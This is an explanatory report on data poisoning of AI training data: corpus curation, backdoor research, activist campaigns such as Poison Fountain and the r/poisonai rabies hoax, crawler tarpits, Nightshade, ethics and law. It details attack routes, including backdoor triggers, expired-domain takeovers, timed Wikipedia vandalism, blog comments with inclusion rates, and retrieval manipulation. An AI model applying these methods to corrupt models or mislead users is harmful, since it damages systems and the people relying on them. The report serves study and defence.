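# Data poisoning of AI training sets by activist groups

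## What data poisoning is and how a training corpus is made

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in an AI model's training data to change what the model learns. This report covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each one learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anybody can publish. Some groups opposed to AI try to exploit this by publishing false, broken or meaningless text, hoping that companies will train on it and end up with worse models.

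Companies discard most of the web text they collect, so what a planted page could do depends partly on how they choose what to keep.

### From web page to training text

The process starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Crawling at scale is expensive, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers start instead from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken since 2007.

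Turning those snapshots into a corpus is called curation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe it in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*. They built a corpus called Dolma 3 for the Olmo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models. They started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024 and containing 252.6 billion documents.

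A saved page is mostly code, menus and cookie notices, so the first step is to extract the plain text. How this is done affects the finished model. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on text from three extraction methods. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text scored 20.7 on their core set of tests, while the models trained on text from two stricter extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5.

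Developers next filter the pages with simple rules that take little compute. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and pages with common spam phrases. They then ran a small language classifier on the remaining pages and kept those it classified as English. Together, these steps removed 84.6% of the documents. Other developers work in much the same order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes similar rules and a block on web domains already known to be malicious.

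The next step is removing duplicates. In Dolma 3, the first pass removed exact copies, which made up 67% of what was left after the earlier steps. A second pass removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. A third pass cut long passages that recurred across the corpus. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb less thoroughly. When they removed near-copies across all 96 of their snapshots at once, the models they trained on the result hardly improved, and in the one old snapshot they examined closely, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stays unchanged for years can appear many times in FineWeb but only once in Dolma 3.

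After that, most developers use a model to rate the text's quality. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text. Their examples of good text were sample answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. They kept the top-scoring 10% of documents; keeping 15% or 20% produced worse models. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar classifier to decide how often to include each page. They sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, left out the low tiers and repeated the best pages up to seven times. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes an additional classifier that looks for factual knowledge in pages of middling quality, which a strict filter would discard.

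Last, developers mix the web text with other sources. In the final Dolma 3 mix, 76.1% of the text came from Common Crawl, 13.6% from scientific PDFs and 6.9% from computer code. Most of the rest came from mathematics and encyclopedias. About 3.15 billion crawled documents contributed to the mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start.

Developers use the finished corpus for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Many developers now add a shorter stage, mid-training, on more carefully chosen text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for completing tasks.

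Activists who publish on the web mainly target pretraining, because most crawled text is used there. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often buy post-training data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of that much less.

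### How large corpora are, and how much of the web they keep

The best public figures for corpus size come from open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. The *GLM-5* report gives 28.5 trillion training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 trillion for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion, in 119 languages and dialects. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports 20.7 trillion. Four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, share a corpus of 22 trillion, while the largest of the six trained on 15.1 trillion. Olmo 3's corpus is much smaller, at a little under 6 trillion.

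These counts are only roughly comparable because each developer splits text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the methods used for comparable models would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models produced them. Some synthetic text is still based on web pages. Nvidia's developers made 2.1 trillion new tokens by having a model rephrase pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). A false statement on one of those pages could presumably survive the rephrasing, whereas scrambled text seems less likely to.

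How much of the crawl survives depends on where one starts counting:

| Corpus | Starting text | What remained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM (Li and colleagues) | 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl before 2023 | 3.8 trillion tokens | 1.6% |
| Dolma 3 (Ettinger and colleagues) | 252.6 billion documents | 9.7 billion documents, before the final mix | 3.8% |
| FineWeb (Penedo and colleagues) | 36 trillion tokens, already filtered for language and basic quality | 15 trillion tokens | 42% |

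A particular page's odds of surviving the filters can differ greatly from the shares in the first two rows, because most of the loss has nothing to do with quality. *FLUX* (2026) reports the losses from each filter for a sample of a 2025 crawl, and language identification alone removed 81% of the tokens. Only 8.8% of the sample remained before deduplication, but that was about 46% of the text that had passed the language check. A fluent English page on an ordinary website has much better odds than the overall share suggests, and a page of symbols has worse odds.

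All these figures come from developers who chose to publish them. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 open-weight releases against a fixed list of disclosure criteria. They found the size of the corpus in 23, an explanation of how the developer acquired the data in only five, and a sufficient breakdown by subject domain in none. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets. Outsiders therefore have to use the open examples to infer how the training data for the most widely used chatbots is prepared, and the companies that make those chatbots may well filter more strictly or differently.

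### Three things a poisoner might want

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model that normally wrote English but switched to German after a trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers have no reason to type the trigger.

An attacker can plant a false claim without a trigger. Suppose a group publishes many pages giving the wrong opening year for a well-known bridge. If the poisoning works, anyone who asks when the bridge opened gets the wrong year, and the model otherwise works as well as before.

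The third aim is overall degradation, which means making the model worse at everything. A group might publish masses of scrambled sentences in the hope that the model will write, reason and code less well for every user. Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers, has declared this aim. Penedo and colleagues say that training on gibberish and other unnatural text can harm a model, which is one reason developers filter it out.

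The planted text competes with a different amount of other text in each case. A trigger can be a phrase that hardly occurs anywhere else, so almost nothing in the corpus teaches the model to do something different after it. The wrong year for the bridge competes with every page that has the right one, and text meant to degrade the whole model competes with the whole corpus. The amount of planted text needed probably rises in that order, although only experiments can show by how much.

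News of a poisoning experiment often blurs these aims. In their largest experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, so that they wrote gibberish after a trigger and normal text without it. The researchers chose this design because their imagined attacker needs to stay hidden. They call it a denial-of-service attack, which makes it especially easy to mistake for overall degradation. Because the models were meant to work normally without the trigger, we can learn little from the experiment about how much bad text would make a model worse for everybody.

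### Counting poison

A corpus's poison count is the number of poisoned documents it contains, and its poison rate is the share of its training tokens that are poisoned. The choice of measure hardly matters for a small corpus, but in a large one the same attack can look large by count and small by rate.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for their gibberish backdoor at every model size they tried. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes 420,000 poisoned tokens. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison rate was

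420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

Put the same 250 documents into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what the largest K2-Horizon model trained on, and the rate becomes

420,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000028%.

Both corpora contain 250 poisoned documents, but the poisoning rate is lower in the larger one by a factor of almost 58. An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned documents therefore has no more work to do as corpora grow, while one who needs a fixed rate has much more. Earlier research on pretraining often assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. With documents of the same length, that would take about 155,000 poisoned documents in the smaller corpus and almost 9 million in the larger.

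A claim that some tiny percentage of poisoned data "is enough" means little without the size of the corpus and the aim of the attack. The number of poisoned pages is also ambiguous. Curation may reduce a thousand identical pages to one, or repeat a highly rated page seven times, so the number of pages a group publishes, the number that reach the corpus and the number of times the model trains on them can all differ.

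### Training or looking it up?

Many chatbots can search the web while they answer. This is called retrieval, and it changes the answer without changing the model. If somebody posts a hoax on Monday and a chatbot repeats it on Thursday, the chatbot almost certainly found it through a search.

The timing rules out pretraining in such a case. For the three models here, the crawled text ends between half a year and a year before release. Olmo 3 came out late in 2025 with crawled text ending in December 2024. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, from April 2026, used crawls up to October 2025. *Nemotron 3 Nano* appeared in December 2025, and its newest snapshot is from around the middle of that year. Training takes up a good part of the gap. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days for the pretraining and mid-training of their larger model, before any post-training.

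When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, the first thing to check is therefore the date the claim appeared. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. If the claim appeared after the cutoff, the chatbot found it by searching, or the user supplied it. An earlier date is less conclusive, because different parts of a corpus can have different cutoffs. The web pages in Dolma 3 run to the end of 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. Post-training data may also be newer than the rest.

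A link to the page with the false claim is a more direct sign that the chatbot retrieved the claim through search. Retrieval is also likely if the answer closely follows the page's wording while the search tool is running. A lack of links is only weak evidence against retrieval, since a chatbot may not list every page it read.

The best way to check whether a false claim came from a search or from the model's training is to switch search off and ask again in a new conversation, without mentioning the claim, because models tend to accept the assumptions in a question. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a search. If it comes back over several attempts, the model has probably learned it, though the model could also be guessing. A wrong guess is quite likely to match a simple detail such as a year, but unlikely to match an odd and specific story. The test is more reliable with an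 open-weight model, because a researcher can run it on a machine with no internet connection.

A company can drop a bad page from its search results the same day, but a false claim that a model has learned persists until the developer corrects it with further training or replaces the model.

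## Activist campaigns to poison training data

Reporters use "data poisoning" for several projects that share a dislike of AI companies but have little else in common. One group offers website owners faulty code to serve to crawlers, and another posts invented news on Reddit. Some programmers have built traps that waste crawlers' time, and some artists alter their pictures before posting them so that models learn the wrong thing from them.

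### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain openly aims to degrade AI models overall. Its anonymous organisers launched it in early January 2026, and the technology news site The Register reported on it on 11 January. According to Futurism, another technology site, the organisers say on their website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They add, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

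The organisers ask website owners to hide certain links in their pages, so they do not have to break into anyone's computers. A crawler that follows one of these links receives poisoned text, which is computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. The organisers promise a practically endless supply of it. A logic error lets a program run but makes it do the wrong thing, for example by leaving the last item out of a total. Code like this looks normal at first glance, unlike a page of scrambled sentences.

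Code may be harder to get into a training corpus than ordinary prose. A page of code on a gardening website, for example, would first have to pass filters meant for prose, such as Dolma 3's limit on symbols.

The Register's source said five people were involved. Futurism writes that the members work for major US AI companies, while the security news site Red Hot Cyber writes that only some of them do. Both articles, like SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, rely on The Register, so all three trace back to the same anonymous source. The claim matters if true, because insiders might know how their employers filter data, but outsiders cannot check it while the members stay anonymous.

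Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, which Anthropic published in October 2025. Poison Fountain's supporters take the experiment as proof that models are easy to subvert, although it tested a backdoor rather than overall degradation.

The campaign's Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, urges people to feed crawlers as much poisoned material as they can. It aims to serve one terabyte per day by the end of 2026. That target counts what websites send to crawlers, not what remains after developers curate their training data, and reaching it would not show that any model gets worse.

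It is unknown how close the community had come to its goal by autumn 2026. Only the people who run the servers can count what they send, and they have an interest in reporting a high number. No publicly known fault in a model has been traced to Poison Fountain. A small effect would be hard to see from outside, because nobody can compare a commercial model with the same model trained without the poison. Futurism also leaves open whether many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the material. Developers can also collect samples of the poison, since it is public, which could make filtering easier.

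### r/poisonai and the rabies hoax

r/poisonai is a separate Reddit community with a different method. Its members post invented statements as if they were facts. The Romanian news site Gândul, in *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit de rabie*, gives two examples: that blue whales are really orange, and that watering a brick can make a house grow. Another of their stories makes Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, president of the United States, according to The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*. These posts are attempts to plant false claims, whereas Poison Fountain's faulty code has no particular claim to spread.

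In June 2026, Gândul put the community's membership at about 45,000. Two months later, *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026), an article in an Australian advertising trade magazine, gave 46,000 but called the forum "r/poison". Gray almost certainly meant r/poisonai, because the article credits the forum with the rabies hoax and the two counts are close. Either number greatly overstates how many people poison data, since joining a Reddit community takes one click and Gândul reports only dozens of posts about the community's most popular false story.

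In that story, Vice President JD Vance died of rabies on 5 June 2026. In a sequel, President Donald Trump died two days later because Vance had bitten him. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had supposedly told Trump the bite would give him superpowers. The posts were obviously false, and one that Gray quotes gives Vance's age as 205.

On 25 June, Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died of Rabies* that the search engine DuckDuckGo was presenting both deaths as fact in its AI-written answers. Gândul reported that the Brave browser's AI assistant also repeated the false story.

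#### Training or retrieval?

Some accounts treat the hoax as a case of poisoned training. Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed and regurgitated" the story. An entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, attributes the incident to "poisoned training or input data", which leaves open whether the training data or the input data was poisoned. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

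The timing all but rules out pretraining, because only 18 days separate Trump's supposed death from Dellinger's article, and developers need months to get from a crawl to a finished model. Dellinger lists five models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use. It is not clear which of them produced the rabies answer, but one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had been public since August 2025.

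According to Gândul, the answer cited an article from a website called WKNA News, which told the story of the bite, and an ABC News report about a real case of rabies in Ohio. The ABC report mentioned neither Trump nor Vance. One would expect this mix of sources if the search engine had looked for pages about rabies and the model had combined the results. One would not expect the Ohio case to appear if the model had learned the story in training.

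Two smaller facts fit the same explanation. Members of r/poisonai complained about answers from other AI models that correctly described the story as false, so the claim had not spread through models in general. Soon after the reports, DuckDuckGo announced that it had resolved the problem and would change how its answer feature, Search Assist, handles such cases. It could do that without waiting for a new model.

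The hoax almost certainly relied on retrieval, though nobody seems to have asked the same model the question with search switched off. The group got a false claim into a search product for a while but did not change the underlying models.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the answer. The Western Journal describes a screenshot in which a user asked when Trump had died of rabies, which assumes that he had. But if Gray is right that users who only asked whether the president was dead got the same answer, the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

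#### How a joke became a source

The cited sources suggest that the joke reached DuckDuckGo's answer indirectly, through a WKNA News page that looked like local news. Gândul describes WKNA News as a site that imitates a local newsroom and publishes false and automatically produced material, including several jokes taken straight from Reddit. The Western Journal, relaying Futurism, calls the site satirical and attributes the hoax to the volume of posts on Reddit. However, the WKNA News page may have influenced the answer more than dozens of those posts did.

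Other cases also suggest that very little text is needed to manipulate AI systems that retrieve web pages. Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University studied AI agents that search the web before they answer. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports their finding that as few as 13 words of text retrieved from a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could get the agents to pass on spam or scams fairly consistently.

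In February 2026, a technology journalist published an article on his own website ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They must have retrieved the article from the web, because one day is too short for it to have entered their training data, but the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the incident under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

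A hoax that targets retrieval can still enter training data later. Developers may crawl the rabies posts for a future corpus, but they would also crawl the news coverage that debunks them. A model trained on both might well learn, correctly, that Reddit users once fooled a search engine.

Whether the hoax succeeded depends on what the people behind it wanted. Dellinger says the community wanted to produce misinformation that AI models would take in uncritically. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, says instead that the Reddit users wanted to draw attention to problems with AI. By that measure they did well, since news sites in several countries covered the story. In a reply that came close to conceding their point, Brave said that search engines and AI systems are not oracles of truth, that results may reflect fabricated articles for a time, and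 that users should check the sources.

Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University whom Gray interviewed, thinks such attacks are quite effective. He compares them to companies tailoring their marketing so that chatbots will recommend their brands. He also doubts that one hostile forum would put AI companies off Reddit. He says they are prepared to accept some poison because they also get grammar, vocabulary and jargon from the site. This is a reason to doubt that r/poisonai could do much damage to training, because a post about orange whales is still a good example of an English sentence.

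### Traps for crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it. Several programmers have responded with tarpits, programs that trap unwelcome crawlers. The two best known are Nepenthes and iocaine.

A programmer who uses the name Aaron wrote Nepenthes and named it after a carnivorous plant. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, the program produces a page of random links that all lead back into Nepenthes. A crawler that downloads those pages finds more such links and can go on indefinitely. A site owner can use the program to shield real pages, or purely as a trap to use up the crawler's time and computing power.

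Gergely Nagy, the developer of iocaine, got the idea from Nepenthes. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, AI crawlers were using up nearly all of his server's bandwidth at the time, and he was already blocking them and trying to poison models by a simpler method. He explains in iocaine's documentation that the program only generates garbage and doesn't try to slow crawlers down. A website's owner places it behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request to the site and sends the normal pages to people and the garbage to AI crawlers.

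Like Poison Fountain, both tools can put nonsense into a crawl, but they can work without affecting any model. An AI company that notices a website sending its crawler endless junk might put the site on a blocklist. This would defeat Poison Fountain's purpose, because its material would no longer reach the company, but the owner of a small site with an overloaded server would welcome it. If the company does not notice, it pays to download and store pages that its filters will probably throw away, and with iocaine it still fails to get the real text.

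A tarpit is worthwhile only if it uses up more of the crawler operator's resources than the site's. The site also spends bandwidth and computing power on every junk page, and the operator can limit its losses by capping the number of pages it takes from one site. A single tarpit therefore costs a large company almost nothing. If enough sites used tarpits, crawling without permission could become more expensive for everyone who does it.

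It is unclear how many sites use these traps. Aaron told Ars Technica that only a handful of site owners had contacted him but that his server logs showed people already deploying Nepenthes. Ars Technica notes that site owners are discouraged from announcing their traps, which makes them harder to count.

There is little evidence that tarpits damage models. Ars Technica mentions a 2021 study in which stronger poisoning attacks got past defences that clean training data, but those attacks used data chosen to do the most harm, not the random garbage that tarpits produce. Jürgen Geuter, an AI critic interviewed by the magazine, values tarpits mainly as a "powerful symbol" of resistance, whether or not they do meaningful damage.

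### Glaze, Nightshade and altered pictures

Artists have had poisoning tools for longer than writers. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed Glaze and Nightshade in 2023 for people who did not want image generators to learn from their work. Both make small changes to a picture's pixels that a person barely notices but that considerably affect what a model learns from the picture.

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. During training, the software converts each picture into a list of numbers that represents features such as shapes, textures and style. Two pictures can look almost the same to a person and still produce different lists. Glaze uses this to disguise an artist's style by making small changes to the pictures. If somebody trains a model to imitate an artist's charcoal portraits, the altered portraits might register as a different style, and the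 imitations would then fail to match the artist's work.

Nightshade attacks the link between a picture and its caption. It alters a picture of a dog so that a person still sees a dog, but a model detects features closer to a cat's. The caption still says "dog", so a model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The Nightshade paper reports that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the results for one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. So few are enough because they compete only with other pictures of the same subject, and even a huge training set may contain few of those.

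Nightshade is therefore closer to planting a false claim than to degrading a model overall, and its results are weak evidence about poisoning text, which has no pixels to adjust. Someone who wants to teach a language model that whales are orange generally has to write that claim where a person or a filter can read it.

The protection is also weaker than many artists may think. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), a Polish review of these methods, discusses a study which concluded that such tools give artists a false sense of security. Automatically resizing a picture can be enough to get around the protection. Artists are also at a lasting disadvantage because they choose one tool before publishing a picture, while someone who wants to copy the style can keep trying methods until one works, including methods developed after the picture was posted.

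LightShed, which academic researchers presented in 2025, exploits the fact that the protection tools are public. Anyone can run Nightshade on thousands of ordinary pictures to produce before-and-after pairs. LightShed learns from such pairs to recognise an altered picture, estimate what the tool added and subtract it. Artists cannot recall pictures that are already online and protect them again with a newer tool.

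Wilkowski raises two further doubts. Each artist has to know about the tools and apply them to each work, so most pictures online will stay unprotected. The Chicago researchers also developed Glaze with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in mind, so it may have no effect on newer systems such as GPT or Gemini that handle text and images together.

### Is poisoning justified?

Campaigners make two main arguments, and the two support different campaigns.

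Some activists poison training data because AI companies copied writing, art and code from the web without asking, and some of those companies now sell products that compete with the people who made the work. An article from The Conversation, which SoylentNews reposted as *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, cites a description of generative AI in the United Kingdom as "industrial scale theft" that threatens a creative sector with more than 2.4 million jobs. It compares data poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus and to sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls.

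The salt is a better comparison than Rosa Parks. Parks acted in public, and the police arrested her. The philosopher John Rawls made openness part of his influential definition of civil disobedience, because such acts are meant to appeal to other citizens' sense of justice. Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous, and their method works only as long as nobody notices the poisoned pages. Secrecy does not settle whether they are wrong, since people have also defended secret sabotage in some circumstances, but comparing them to Parks gives them some credit they have not earned.

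Consent is a good argument for Glaze and for tarpits that catch crawlers ignoring robots.txt, because they protect particular work and do not harm companies that respect the owner's wishes. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, one commenter interpreted that campaign as a similar kind of lock, which gives poison to companies that steal data and real data to those that pay. Another replied that the project's website does not read like that at all. The reply seems right, because the organisers want to damage machine intelligence, which they think is dangerous, and paying for data would not make it less dangerous.

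The activists argue that AI is dangerous and that nothing except poisoning will work against it. The insider who spoke to The Register said that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". A commenter on Hacker News argued more modestly that even if poisoning never defeats the AI companies, making their models worse for a while would allow time for "a real action".

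This argument depends on poisoning causing a real delay, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that a worse model is safer, but if the danger lies in powerful systems that behave unpredictably, making them less reliable seems unlikely to reduce it. Many people now use models to write software, and a model that had learned bugs from Poison Fountain would presumably pass some of them on. The people who end up with the faulty software might have had no say in how the model's developer collected its data.

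TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes a more general version of the objection that poisoning could harm bystanders. Large AI companies filter and review their data, but hospitals, banks and government agencies may use specialised models trained on narrower data with fewer checks. Its hypothetical examples are a medical assistant that gives excellent advice except about one condition, and banking software that gets a hidden security flaw with every update.

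Both cases are hypothetical and describe precise attacks with a chosen target, which Poison Fountain is not attempting. The worry about smaller developers is still reasonable, because a university group may not have the staff to look for a new kind of poison that a company with a large data team could remove. Small developers can partly protect themselves by starting from an already filtered corpus, such as FineWeb.

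The rabies hoax hit the wrong target. It embarrassed DuckDuckGo, a search engine popular with people who dislike AI, and left the companies that trained the models largely unaffected. Earlier in June, DuckDuckGo had launched a browser extension that offered search without AI, and Dellinger reports that installations of its app had risen by 30% as people looked for an alternative to Google. Dellinger, however, blames DuckDuckGo for keeping its AI answers at all.

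Wilkowski is sympathetic to the complaints about AI companies but doubts that most of these methods amount to resistance. An attack on one product works only until its owner updates the defences, and meanwhile the tools that worry illustrators keep improving. Wilkowski argues that to change this, an attack would have to make AI useless for at least some important purposes. Training data looks like the most promising target because developers have too much of it to control fully.

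### The legal position

According to an article in The Conversation, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. People who poison data might face criminal penalties under American or British laws on computer fraud and misuse, but the article describes their legal status as unclear.

Part of the difficulty is that those laws are aimed mainly at intruders. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers, among other things, sending code or information to a computer in order to damage it without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair how a computer works. Somebody who publishes faulty code on their own website has not entered anybody's system. The AI company's crawler visited the site and copied the code, perhaps after the owner had asked for crawlers to stay away. A defence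 lawyer would surely stress this. A prosecutor could answer that the owner delivered the code on purpose, by hiding the link from people and intending a crawler to find it.

Intent would probably matter a great deal in a legal dispute. An artist who uses Glaze can say they were protecting a picture. Poison Fountain's organisers have announced in writing that they want to inflict damage, and a website owner who joins them knowing this would have trouble claiming a purely defensive purpose. An AI company would have difficulty proving damage, because it would have to show that these particular pages reached its corpus and made its model worse. To show this, it might have to reveal how it filters its data.

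The Conversation's article adds that interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. Those terms would apply to the company's customers, but a website owner without an account may not have agreed to them. People who post on somebody else's platform are bound by that platform's rules instead. The Reddit policy that a spokesperson described to Gray prohibits AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but it does not clearly cover a rabies joke written by a person.

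Governments do not treat all data poisoning as hostile. The Australian Federal Police, for example, worked with Monash University to create Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their own photographs before posting them to make them harder to use in deepfakes.

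## How planted text reaches a training corpus

A model can learn from a planted page only if a crawler saves the page and the developer then keeps it. In most early research on poisoning, researchers skipped this step and put bad examples straight into a training set to measure the effect. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways an outsider could get content into a real dataset.

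### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The first way works on datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million pictures with their captions, and anyone training on it downloads the pictures from the original websites. If the domain name of one of those websites lapses, somebody else can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses.

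Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets that list links to pictures. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the pictures were on expired domains, and the oldest datasets had the most. Buying control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, would have cost $60. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, domains costing less than $1,000 gave control of 0.1% of its pictures, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some domains had expired in that time.

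The researchers bought six lapsed domains that each dataset linked to, to see whether people still downloaded pictures from them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent back only error messages. On their own machines, they trained an image model on LAION-400M after swapping in 1,000 poisoned pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model then mislabelled 60% of the targeted pictures in the way they had chosen. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used this method, and the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

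Expired domains matter less for language models because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. Someone who buys an expired domain can therefore change future snapshots but not old ones.

Planted text can also reach a training corpus through copies of Wikipedia. The site asks developers not to crawl its live pages and regularly publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia for them to use. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they used 18 months of editing history to work out how long bad edits last, and concluded that about 6.5% of well-timed ones would have ended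 up in the English copy.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. Doing so would mean vandalising every article within about a day, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would block the attacker long before that. For a smaller attack, the figure is more useful as the chance of a single edit reaching a copy of Wikipedia, about one in 15. Getting 250 altered articles into a copy would take about 3,850 edits, which administrators would probably notice. Trying the same article several times might work better. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias they checked were easier to poison than the English one.

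The picture datasets are now better protected. After a warning from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets published a hash for each picture, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program. The check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their warning had no hashes.

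LAION (2024), the organisation behind LAION-400M, has since replaced its larger dataset, LAION-5B, with a new version to remove links to suspected child abuse images. The change was not a response to poisoning, but the new version lists a hash with each address, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could remove planted text first. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but it is unclear whether the foundation changed its procedure. Common Crawl is harder to protect than Wikipedia because there is no trusted original of the web to compare it with, no editors check its pages, and legitimate pages change all the time.

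### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Most of the rest come from ordinary websites, and many of those let strangers add text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under an article or blog post would end up in a training corpus. They call this the inclusion probability and calculate it in three steps:

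inclusion probability = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text is captured) × P(text is not filtered)

For the first step, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The second step covers crawling and text extraction. To avoid spamming real websites, the researchers replaced the comments on saved pages with their own text, then ran the extraction program that Dolma 3's developers had used. The extracted text still contained the planted comments 71.9% of the time.

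They then put the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The simple rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. The English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Altogether 5.5% of the pages got through, so the result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The planted comments had little effect on how many pages the filters removed. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate with planted comments. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a false comment usually stays in the corpus if it appears under a well-written article, but is removed along with the rest of the page if it appears on a spam site.

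Anyone can pay to have text appear on thousands of websites, but adverts fail as a route into a training corpus because Common Crawl saves each page before its adverts load. When a browser opens a page with an advertising slot, a script runs a quick auction, and the winning advert arrives from another company's server. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on saved pages and found that about 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert.

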